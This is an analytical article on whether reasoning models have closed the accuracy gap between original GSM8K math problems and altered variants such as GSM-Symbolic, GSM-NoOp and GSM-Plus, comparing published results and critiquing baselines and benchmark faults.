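# Whether reasoning models have closed the perturbation gap on grade-school math variants

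## The tests and what a perturbation gap measures

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems that researchers have used since 2021 to test multi-step reasoning in language models. By mid-2024 the best models answered more than 95% of its test problems correctly. Around the same time, several groups altered the problems slightly, by changing a name or a number or by adding a sentence, and found that most models then scored lower, some of them much lower. The perturbation gap is a model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the altered versions. Most of the models in those early tests wrote only a short piece of working before answering. Since September 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working first, and researchers have run a second round of studies to test whether these models lose accuracy in the same way.

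### GSM8K and contamination

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Of these, 1,319 now serve as the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, 72. Contractors wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a problem entered the set only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the problems have serious errors.

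The problems have been on the public internet ever since, and developers train language models on internet text. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce answers from that data, in which case its score overstates how well it solves new problems.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with newly commissioned problems in the style of GSM8K. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model, and 1,205 remained after checks and matching for difficulty. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and the models that most readily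 generated GSM8K's own test problems tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization accounted for only part of its GSM8K score.

Altering existing problems is quicker than writing a fresh test this carefully, and it gives every new problem an original to compare it with. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took this approach partly because of contamination and partly because a fixed set of questions yields a single score and doesn't allow controlled changes. Altered problems offer less protection against contamination once they are public too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the GSM-Symbolic problems, acknowledges that they were online before that model's training data ended and may be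 part of it.

### The gap as a number

Written out, with accuracy as a percentage:

perturbation gap = accuracy on the original problems − accuracy on the altered problems

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 original problems and 4,600 of 5,000 altered ones. Its accuracies are 95.0% and 92.0%, so the gap is 3.0 percentage points. A negative gap means the model did better on the altered problems.

We can't tell from the subtraction alone what caused the 3-point gap. The model may be able to solve 92% of problems of this type, however they are worded, and have memorized the answers to another 3% of the originals. In that case, memorization raised the original score and the alteration did no harm. Or the model may have memorized nothing, and the new wording causes it to fail on 3% of the problems. Or the altered problems may be a little harder, in which case a careful schoolchild would lose points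 too. Which of these explanations are possible depends on what the test-makers changed.

### Four kinds of alteration

The table below applies the main kinds of change to one invented problem.

| Kind | Wording | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mara fills 6 trays with 4 seedlings each and gives 5 seedlings to a neighbor. How many seedlings does she have left? | 6 × 4 − 5 | 19 |
| Template variant | Tomas fills 8 trays with 3 seedlings each and gives 7 seedlings to a neighbor. How many seedlings does he have left? | 8 × 3 − 7 | 17 |
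| Added-step variant | As the original, but before the question: "She then fills 2 more trays with 4 seedlings each." | 6 × 4 − 5 + 2 × 4 | 27 |
| Irrelevant-clause variant | As the original, but before the question: "Three of the trays are green." | 6 × 4 − 5 | 19 |
| Changed-condition variant | As the original, but Mara gives away 5 of the trays | (6 − 5) × 4 | 4 |
| Changed-condition variant with no answer | As the original, but Mara gives away "some seedlings" | none | cannot be determined |

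Template variants and irrelevant-clause variants keep the derivation of the correct answer the same. In a template variant the numbers may change, so the test-maker has to compute a new correct answer for each version. *GSM-SEM* (2026) avoids this by rewriting the story around a problem and leaving its answer fixed. In an irrelevant-clause variant the relevant numbers also stay the same, and the only new task is to ignore the added clause. Anyone who can really solve the original should be able to solve both, so a gap on these two kinds of variant is the most direct sign of fragility. For irrelevant-clause variants, this holds only if the added clause is actually irrelevant, as the test-maker intended.

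An added-step variant makes the solution longer, so we should expect some loss of accuracy. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve about 96% of two-step problems like the original above and about 92% of four-step problems like the lengthened version. This produces a gap of almost 4 points even though the model's reliability per step has not changed.

A changed-condition variant needs a different derivation from the original problem, or has none. A model may answer the familiar problem instead of the one in the text, as it does when it replies "19" to the version with the trays. When the variant has no answer, the score also depends on what the grader accepts as a correct refusal.

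### How researchers built the main sets

The first widely used set, GSM-IC (for "irrelevant context"), has only irrelevant-clause variants. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from the GSM8K training set and inserted one sentence into each, just before the question. For example, a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for three fairground rides could be given a sentence about her neighbor riding 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. They varied three properties of the sentence independently: whether it stays on the problem's topic, whether the person in it is identified using a name from the problem (as in "Jeanne's neighbor"), and whether its number is within a factor of ten of a number already in the problem. The combinations produced 58,052 problems. The team checked by hand that the added sentences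 were acceptable English and didn't change the standard solution.

The base problems are easy. Sixty of the 100 need only two steps, and Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the prompting methods in their study could solve. This selection raises the baseline and probably widens the gap slightly. With a single worked example in the prompt, one of OpenAI's Codex models solved 95% of the unaltered problems. Besides average accuracy, the team reported a stricter score that credits a base problem only if the model solves every altered version of it. On this score, no prompting method in its basic form got credit for more than 18% of the base problems it had solved.

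GSM-Plus covers far more ground. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-PLUS*, altered each of the 1,319 test problems in eight ways, for 10,552 variants in all. Their running example is a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, for $18. The eight alterations are:

- numerical substitution, which swaps numbers for others of the same length (16 eggs become 20);
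- digit expansion, which makes numbers longer (16 becomes 1600);
- integer-decimal-fraction conversion ($2 becomes $2.50);
- adding operation, which brings in a further step (Janet also uses two eggs for a hair mask);
- reversing operation, which states the $18 and asks for the price of an egg;
- problem understanding, which rephrases the text and leaves the content alone;
- distractor insertion, which adds a statement on the same topic with no effect on the answer;
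- critical thinking, which deletes a fact the solution needs, so that the right response is to point out that it is missing.

The first three are template variants, although long numbers and fractions also make the arithmetic harder. Rephrasing belongs with them because it also preserves the derivation. Adding an operation gives an added-step variant, and both reversal and deletion give changed-condition variants. The duck problem has an unusual distractor, in which Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbor gives her two replacements. The answer is still $18, but a reader has to notice that the two amounts cancel, which takes more work than ignoring an irrelevant detail like the color of a tray.

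GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, drafted the variants, and human annotators revised 18.85% of them. The annotators checked for faults such as distractors that changed the answer, and passed 97.49% of the rephrasings and 88.25% of the distractors but only 29.76% of the reversals. The finished variants do not seem to be harder for people. On a sample of 50 original problems and their variants, three annotators averaged 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the variants, a gap of about −2 points.

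Li and colleagues report the loss as a relative figure, the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of altered to original accuracy. GPT-4 scored 93.25% on GSM8K and 85.58% on GSM-Plus, a gap of 7.67 points and a drop rate of 8.23%. LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker open model from Meta, fell from 13.42% to 8.12%. Its gap is smaller, at 5.30 points, but its drop rate is 39.49%, so the two measures rank the models in opposite order. The measures are easy to confuse, and *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026) gives GPT-4's 8.23% as an absolute drop, beside two accuracies that differ by 7.67 points.

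The gap is also a net figure. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved both the original problem and its variant in 81.54% of pairs, which implies that it solved only the original in 11.71% and only the variant in 4.04%. The difference between those last two figures is the 7.67-point gap. GPT-4's answers were therefore less stable than the gap alone suggests. A single GSM-Plus score also combines eight kinds of alteration. Without the variants that lack a necessary fact, GPT-4's gap shrinks to 5.09 points, so that one kind accounted for about 42% of the total loss.

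GSM-Symbolic, from a team mostly at Apple, replaces hand-made variants with templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and turned the names and numbers in each into variables. Every variable has a list or range of permitted values, and conditions keep the result valid, for instance by requiring a division to come out whole. In the paper's example template, a woman gets out *x* building blocks, *y* stuffed animals and *z* stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the toys to a given total. The answer is the number of balls, so the values must satisfy *x* + *y* + *z* + answer = total. A program picks values that meet the conditions and fills in the problem and its solution.

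The team drew 50 instances from each template, producing 5,000 problems, or 50 parallel tests of 100 problems each. Each model therefore gets 50 scores instead of the single score it gets on GSM8K. The team checked ten instances of every template by hand and re-examined any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. It also made versions with only the names or only the numbers changed.

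The number ranges were meant to stay close to those in GSM8K, but some do not. In the toy problem, the original total is 62 and the original answer is 14, while the printed template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that GSM-Symbolic has somewhat more three-digit answers overall, but argue that arithmetic cannot explain the losses. Gemma2-9b-it, a small Google model, got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The model's gap was 7.9 points, so the argument holds for most of the loss but not all of it.

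Two further sets, P1 and P2, add one and two clauses to the templates, respectively, and these clauses affect the answer. In the basic version of one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, so an hour costs $31. P1 lowers the rate again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. P2 keeps that change and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, inserts statements that seem relevant but are meant not to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average, but the intended total still includes those five.

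Later papers have confused these sets. *LPDS* (2026) describes the sentences added in P1 and P2 as irrelevant, but the phone bill example shows that this is wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), whose tests start from the same 100 problems, attributes an accuracy loss of up to 65% to varying the number of clauses, but that figure comes from GSM-NoOp. The figure started much of the debate because Mirzadeh and colleagues took it as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

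GSM-Symbolic also allows more than one baseline. Llama3-8b-instruct, another open Meta model, scored 76.0% on the full GSM8K test, 74.0% on the 100 source problems for the templates and 74.6% on the template variants. Its gap is 1.4 points against the full test and −0.6 against the source problems, so whether the model lost accuracy depends on the baseline. The source problems are the better comparison for template variants. For GSM-NoOp, the best baseline is GSM-Symbolic, because both sets have new numbers but only GSM-NoOp has the extra clause. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, 67.0 points below its score on the source problems and 62.7 below its score on GSM-Symbolic.

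### What makes a model a reasoning model

Researchers designed all three sets for an earlier type of language model. These models learn mainly by predicting text and then by imitating good answers that people have written or selected. Testers use chain-of-thought prompting to get them to work through a problem. The prompt includes either a few problems with worked solutions (eight in the GSM-Symbolic tests) or just an instruction to think step by step. The model's working is usually a few lines long.

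Training a reasoning model targets the working itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its o1 model, describes large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the chain of thought, but gives few details. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives many more. DeepSeek had its first version, R1-Zero, attempt each training question 16 times. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and gave a further reward for following the required format. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation to get a weight, and used the weights to make the better attempts more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 earn the same format reward, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

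R1-Zero was trained without example solutions. During training, its written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (word fragments), and it began to check earlier steps and make new attempts using a different method. The finished R1 went through further stages, including training on example solutions, largely to make its reasoning readable. The reward on mathematics problems still depended on the final answer, not the steps, so training did not penalize a stray number in the reasoning unless it changed the answer.

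## The first results for o1-mini and o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, and Mirzadeh and colleagues published their GSM-Symbolic results a month later. The two o1 models are the only reasoning models among the 25 in the paper. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes o1-preview as an early version of o1, and o1-mini as a faster version that is particularly good at coding. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, is the most useful comparison because it solved the original problems about as often as the o1 models did, without their training in long reasoning.

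### How the team ran the tests

Every model received a prompt with an instruction to solve the questions step by step as an expert would, eight GSM8K problems with worked solutions, and then the new problem. All models except o1-mini and o1-preview used greedy decoding, which always selects the likeliest next token and so produces the same response to the same prompt. OpenAI's interface did not offer this setting for the o1 models, and their responses to an identical prompt varied. Some of the variation in their scores may therefore be unrelated to the changes to the problems.

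The prompt also went against OpenAI's advice. The launch documentation, as quoted in VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1*, warned that techniques such as worked examples "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it", and told users to avoid chain-of-thought prompts because the o1 models already reason internally. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the number of examples made no significant difference in preliminary runs, but they don't say which models they used. The prompt can't have done much harm on ordinary problems, since both o1 models solved at least 93% of the originals. It may have done more harm on problems with irrelevant clauses. GSM8K problems seldom contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so eight of them as examples could lead a model to use every number it is given.

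### Small gaps on two kinds of variant, a large one on the third

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. The first column covers the 100 GSM8K problems that the team turned into templates.

| Model | Source problems | GSM-Symbolic | P1 (one added step clause) | P2 (two added step clauses) | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
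| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered the o1 models' scores little or not at all. Compared with the source problems, o1-mini scored 1.5 points higher on GSM-Symbolic and o1-preview scored 3.3 points lower. New numbers seem unlikely to explain o1-preview's drop, because it scored higher on the P1 and P2 problems, which also have new numbers and are longer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez, 2026) re-examines whether the drops in the GSM-Symbolic paper exceed chance.

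Added steps had a modest effect on o1-mini, o1-preview and GPT-4o. From GSM-Symbolic to P2, o1-mini lost 5.4 points and GPT-4o lost 6.9, while o1-preview gained 1.3. Smaller models lost far more, with GPT-4o-mini falling 19.3 points and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini falling 37.3.

On GSM-NoOp, however, the added clause lowered accuracy from GSM-Symbolic levels by 15.3 points for o1-preview, 28.5 for o1-mini and 31.8 for GPT-4o. o1-preview's error rate tripled, from 7.3% to 22.6%, and o1-mini's rose sixfold, from 5.5% to 34.0%. Still, o1-preview had the best GSM-NoOp score in the paper, 11.4 points above o1-mini, the next best model. o1-mini beat GPT-4o by only 2.9 points, so training in long reasoning didn't guarantee much protection.

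o1-preview also failed inconsistently. Its scores on the 50 versions of GSM-NoOp, each of which has one problem from every template, had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If it had misused the clause in the same templates every time, it would have scored the same on all 50 versions. So its handling of at least some clauses must have changed with the names and numbers, or from one run to the next.

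### Why different figures circulate

A single GSM-NoOp score yields three gaps, depending on the baseline. All figures are in percentage points.

| Baseline | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 31.8 | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| 100 source problems | 31.9 | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| Full GSM8K test | 32.1 | 29.1 | 17.5 |

The paper's bar chart uses the full GSM8K test as its baseline. O1-preview scored 94.9% on that test, which gives the best-known figure for its loss, 17.5 points. The loss is 15.3 points against GSM-Symbolic, the baseline that best isolates the effect of the added clause. The choice of baseline matters less for GPT-4o, which scored about 95% on all three.

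BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* reported a 17.5% performance drop for o1-preview, but the drop was 17.5 percentage points, or 18.4% of the model's original accuracy.

The paper says that more recent models declined more than older ones, but many of the older models solved so few problems to begin with that their scores could not fall far. Of the 21 models in the chart, o1-preview, one of the newest, had the smallest drop.

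### The kiwi problem

In the paper's main example from GSM-NoOp, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, but they still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190.

o1-mini worked out the 88 correctly. It then stated that the five smaller kiwis had to come off Sunday's total, calculated 88 − 5 = 83, and added 44 + 58 + 83 to get 185. There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. The error lies in treating a remark about size as an instruction to subtract, and o1-mini gave no reason for doing so. Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, made the same subtraction and arrived at the same 185.

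Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained similar problems in which a remark of this kind did call for subtraction. Similarly, they found that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. The o1-mini response fits this explanation but can't confirm it. Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI hid the models' reasoning tokens from users of its interface, so the researchers could read the final write-up but not the longer reasoning that came before it.

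BGR's reporter gave the kiwi problem to o1-preview in ChatGPT, and the model counted all the fruit. This doesn't contradict the paper, which shows o1-mini and Llama3-8B failing on that problem, not o1-preview. The paper's examples of o1-preview failing involve a remark about inflation and a plan to donate some bread, and some readers might think these details affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication with newly generated clauses, found no detectable drop in accuracy when it kept only the clauses that were truly irrelevant.

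In launch documentation quoted by Willison, OpenAI advised developers to include only the most relevant information when adding background documents to a prompt, so that the model doesn't overcomplicate its response. The advice concerns documents, not word problems, but it suggests that OpenAI already knew unnecessary material could affect the o1 models' answers.

### Worked examples in the prompt

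Perhaps the models hadn't understood that a problem might contain irrelevant information, in which case a better prompt should help. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding a sentence telling models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information consistently raised accuracy, even on DROP, a test whose questions refer to long passages full of unneeded detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report testing such an instruction. Instead, they changed the eight worked examples in the prompt in two experiments.

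In one experiment, all eight examples were solved GSM-Symbolic versions of the test question. The model saw the right procedure eight times, and the test question differed only in its values and the irrelevant statement. In the other experiment, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions, and each solution ignored the irrelevant statement. The team reports both experiments for four models, none of them a reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

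| Model | GSM-Symbolic, usual examples | GSM-NoOp, usual examples | GSM-NoOp, same question solved eight times | GSM-NoOp, eight other NoOp questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 41.1 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemma2b | 8.2 | 4.7 | 48.3 | 3.1 |

Examples from other NoOp questions did not substantially help any of the four models, and Phi-3-medium's score fell by almost 7 points. Giving the two stronger models eight solutions of the same question barely changed their scores either. The paper concludes from this that the problem is too deep for prompting to fix.

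The two weaker models complicate that conclusion. Gemma2b went from 4.7% to 48.3% when it was shown eight solutions of the same question, although with the usual prompt it solved only 8.2% of such questions even without the irrelevant clause. Most likely it copied the procedure from the examples and put in the new numbers rather than working the problems out. That is pattern matching, and here it gave the right answer. Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8b-instruct would have done much better had they copied too. They may not have done so because their training to follow instructions made them give more weight to every statement in the question. Mistral-7b-v0.1 and Gemma2b are base models without that training. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the result very notable but don't explain it.

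These findings can't be extended to the o1 models with much confidence, because those models had far higher GSM-NoOp scores to begin with and were trained differently.

### The argument for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal. Their alternative is that a language model searches for the closest material in its training data and adapts it. They allow that this goes beyond memorizing wording, since a model may match fairly abstract solution steps. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

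1. A solver that reasons should do equally well whatever names and numbers a problem contains, but the models' scores vary from one version to another and are mostly lower than on the originals.
2. As clauses are added, the number of steps grows steadily, but accuracy falls faster and faster.
3. A solver that understands a problem ignores a statement with no bearing on it, but the models turn such statements into operations.
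4. Worked examples don't cure this, so the models haven't merely misunderstood the task.
5. Matching against training data would explain all of these results, and formal reasoning would not.

The o1 results on changed names and numbers give the argument little support. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of GSM-Symbolic were more than 12 points apart, and its average was well below its original score. The o1 models varied less, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.8 points against 3.0 for Gemma2-9b, and o1-mini's average was above its original score. Even for the weaker models, changing only the names did little harm on average, and five of the six that Mirzadeh and colleagues charted scored slightly higher than on the source problems. In a later version of the paper, they set a stricter standard. A true reasoner that solves the original problem should solve every renamed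 version, and one that fails the original should fail them all. They concede that people make occasional slips, but expect these to be very rare on problems this easy. The o1 models don't meet this standard, but neither would any solver that made a few careless errors.

Added clauses affected the two o1 models differently. Gemma2-9b-it lost 11.0 points from GSM-Symbolic to P1 and another 26.3 from P1 to P2. o1-mini showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale, losing 0.2 and then 5.2 points. o1-preview showed no such pattern, and the paper calls its performance robust at every level of difficulty. The inference from a faster drop at P2 is also weaker than it looks, because an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step, as the paper acknowledges. If the second clause tends to require more work than the first, accuracy will fall faster at P2 for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

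The team trained Phi-3.5-mini further on 10,000 problems from P1, and its accuracy rose slightly on P1 but fell on P2. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 94.0% of P2, compared with 44.8% for Phi-3.5-mini before the extra training. The paper suggests better training data and later-stage training as possible reasons for the o1 models' lead, which is in tension with its conclusion from the Phi-3.5-mini test. That test covered only one small model, so it was weak evidence about training in general.

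For the o1 models, the argument rests mainly on the results with irrelevant clauses. Melanie Mitchell's *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024) describes a third possibility besides formal reasoning and pattern matching, "noisy reasoning", in which a model follows roughly the right procedure but has some chance of error at each step. Noisy reasoning could account for small losses on new numbers and larger ones on longer problems, but it doesn't explain why o1-mini lost 28.5 points on problems that need no additional steps. A model would make this kind of error if it matched familiar problem types and had learned that nearly every number in them is needed, or if it reasoned competently but wrongly assumed that everything in the question was relevant. The scores alone can't separate these two explanations, and the worked-example experiments, which might have helped, did not include the o1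 models.

The paper cautiously concludes that the models' reasoning "may resemble" sophisticated pattern matching more than true logical reasoning. Mehrdad Farajtabar, who led the team, went further in public. The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* quotes him as finding "no evidence of formal reasoning" in language models and predicting that larger models would be better pattern matchers but not necessarily better reasoners. He granted that the o1 models did better but said they still made "silly mistakes".

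Mitchell reports that people already skeptical of machine reasoning welcomed the paper as proof, while others thought its conclusion too strong and expected better prompts to fix the failures. She also points out that the team did not test humans on the altered problems. The GSM-Plus annotators did no worse on variants, but their small sample mixed several kinds of alteration. Mitchell guesses that irrelevant clauses would cause many people to make mistakes too, though they may be able to correct themselves by thinking carefully.

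## Later models on changed names, numbers and added steps

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems to create GSM-Symbolic in 2024, o1-preview lost 3.3 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. Other teams have since run newer reasoning models on the same problems, and most lost less than 4 points. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) chose new numbers by a different method and found losses of about 10 points, though only one of their 14 main models was a reasoning model. The newest model in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from late 2025. There seem to be no published results of this kind for models released in 2026.

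### Changed names and numbers

*GSM-SEM*, from a team at Oracle, covers the most capable of the newer models. Besides testing its own rewritten problems, the team ran 12 models on GSM-Symbolic, GSM-Plus and a paraphrased version of GSM8K. The baseline was always the model's score on the 100 source problems for the GSM-Symbolic templates. The prompt contained no worked examples, and each model attempted each problem at least five times. The table shows the perturbation gap in percentage points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each appear twice because the team ran them at two levels of reasoning effort.

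| Model | Paraphrased GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Plus (seven of eight kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal effort | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 2.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Average of eight models the team counts as non-reasoning | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

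On GSM-Symbolic, the average drop across the six reasoning rows is 2.2 points, barely better than the 2.5 for the other models. Strong models without reasoning training now lose little when names and numbers change, so reasoning models have little room to do better. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5's gap was slightly smaller at medium effort than at minimal effort, but GPT-5.1's more than doubled. On its own rewritten problems, the team noticed that the GPT-5 models overcomplicated things more often than other models did. That might explain GPT-5.1's result, but the team doesn't report how often it happened.

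Some of the loss may come from faulty problems. In one GSM-Symbolic problem that the Oracle team found, Andre catches six cod, but the text gives the weights of only the first, second and last, which isn't enough to work out what he earns by selling all six. Another version, with four cod, has the same fault. The team doesn't estimate how common such faults are. But each template supplies 1% of the GSM-Symbolic problems, so a single template faulty in every version could lower a model's score by up to 1 point, and GPT-5's gap at medium effort is only 1.3 points.

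*Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, by Matthew Kutakh, compares each altered problem with its original. Kutakh drew 1,000 problems at random from GSM-Symbolic and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solve each one and its original. The prompt contained eight solved GSM8K problems, and Kutakh began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". Haiku 4.5 can also reason at length before it answers, but Kutakh doesn't mention turning that mode on, so the results probably describe ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

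Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants, a gap of 1.3 points. Kutakh also had the model write Python code. The gap was 1.7 points when the model wrote one program per problem and 1.4 points when it wrote code one step at a time, with the results fed back to it. The three methods did not differ significantly (p = .096), but that test compares the methods with one another and doesn't show whether any of the three drops is larger than chance would produce.

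All three methods failed every time on one of Kutakh's problems. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Each flower will be 12 inches across, so she has to keep the plants 1.5 feet apart. She owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The answer key divides 111 by 1.5, ignoring the width of the flowers, and gets $342. The model allowed 2.5 feet per plant, one foot for the flower and 1.5 feet for the space, and got about $162. Kutakh blames the model's understanding of the problem but allows that the problem may be ambiguous. The model's reading seems at least as good as the answer key's. A fault like this lowers scores on originals and variants alike, so it has little effect on the gap, but it makes the model look less capable than it is.

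The main source on smaller models is a preliminary experiment by Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*. They tested 21 open models with at most 15 billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic, P1 and P2, using a prompt with no worked examples. About three quarters of the models were reasoning models or had learned from the written reasoning of larger ones. On GSM-Symbolic, the models lost 2.4 points on average. Kirtane and colleagues write that every model lost accuracy, but in their table Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, gained 3.0 points and one Nvidia model stayed level.

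Their baseline is a weak point. They label it "GSM1k", Zhang and colleagues' name for their newly written problems, but describe it as the GSM8K test set. If the description is right, the baseline includes more than 1,200 problems that have no variants in GSM-Symbolic. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests, Llama3-8b-instruct scored 2 points higher on the full test than on the 100 source problems, so this mismatch could account for much of a 2.4-point gap. GSM-Symbolic's somewhat larger numbers could account for some of it too. Gaps this small also change with the test set-up. When Długosz and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests on older open models, the gap for Phi-3-mini fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

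### Added steps

Training in long reasoning made a much bigger difference on problems with extra steps. Kirtane and colleagues tested two Microsoft models with and without that training, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and, in the last column, the gap from GSM-Symbolic to P2, the set with two added clauses.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 | Gap from GSM-Symbolic to P2 |
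|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 89.2 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 63.5 | 22.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.6 | 91.5 | 90.1 | 85.3 | 6.2 |
| Phi-4 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 6.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 95.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 2.8 |

Reasoning training cut the smaller Phi model's accuracy loss by almost three quarters and eliminated the larger one's. The two Qwen3 models show that size matters too. The last model in the table is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by the much larger R1.

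Some of these models show the accelerating decline that Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching. Phi-4-mini lost 7.3 points from GSM-Symbolic to P1 and another 15.6 from P1 to P2. But Phi-4-reasoning, like o1-preview before it, shows no decline. This is better than we would expect, since even a competent reasoner should lose a little on longer problems.

Phi-4-reasoning, however, solved only 90.7% of the original problems, fewer than Phi-4, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with further training, solved only 83.4%. Neither did worse on longer problems, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the low scores. Kirtane and colleagues capped responses at about 14,000 tokens, so some answers may have been incomplete, and the grader may have misread others. Failures like these would occur at a similar rate on every problem set, lowering a model's scores without widening its gap.

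These added-step results come only from small open models. There seem to be no published P1 or P2 scores for o3, GPT-5, the full DeepSeek-R1 or any other large reasoning model since o1-preview.

### GSM-Plus

Every model the Oracle team tested had a larger gap on GSM-Plus than on GSM-Symbolic, and the GSM-Plus gaps look much like those of older models. GPT-4 lost 5.1 points on GSM-Plus in 2024, not counting the variants with a missing fact. In the Oracle team's test, o3 also lost 5.1 points. The team left out the same variants because its other tests all have a single final answer. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4's figure covers the whole GSM8K test and o3's covers 100 problems.

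The Oracle team's averages combine seven kinds of alteration, including added steps, reversed questions and irrelevant statements. In the original tests, Li and colleagues found that models mostly kept their accuracy when a problem was rephrased or its numbers were replaced with others of the same length. They lost far more accuracy from the three alterations named above. If the newer models follow the same pattern, most of their 4- to 6-point losses come from variants that are harder or contain an irrelevant statement. None of the team's 14 model settings lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on paraphrased problems, which fits this pattern.

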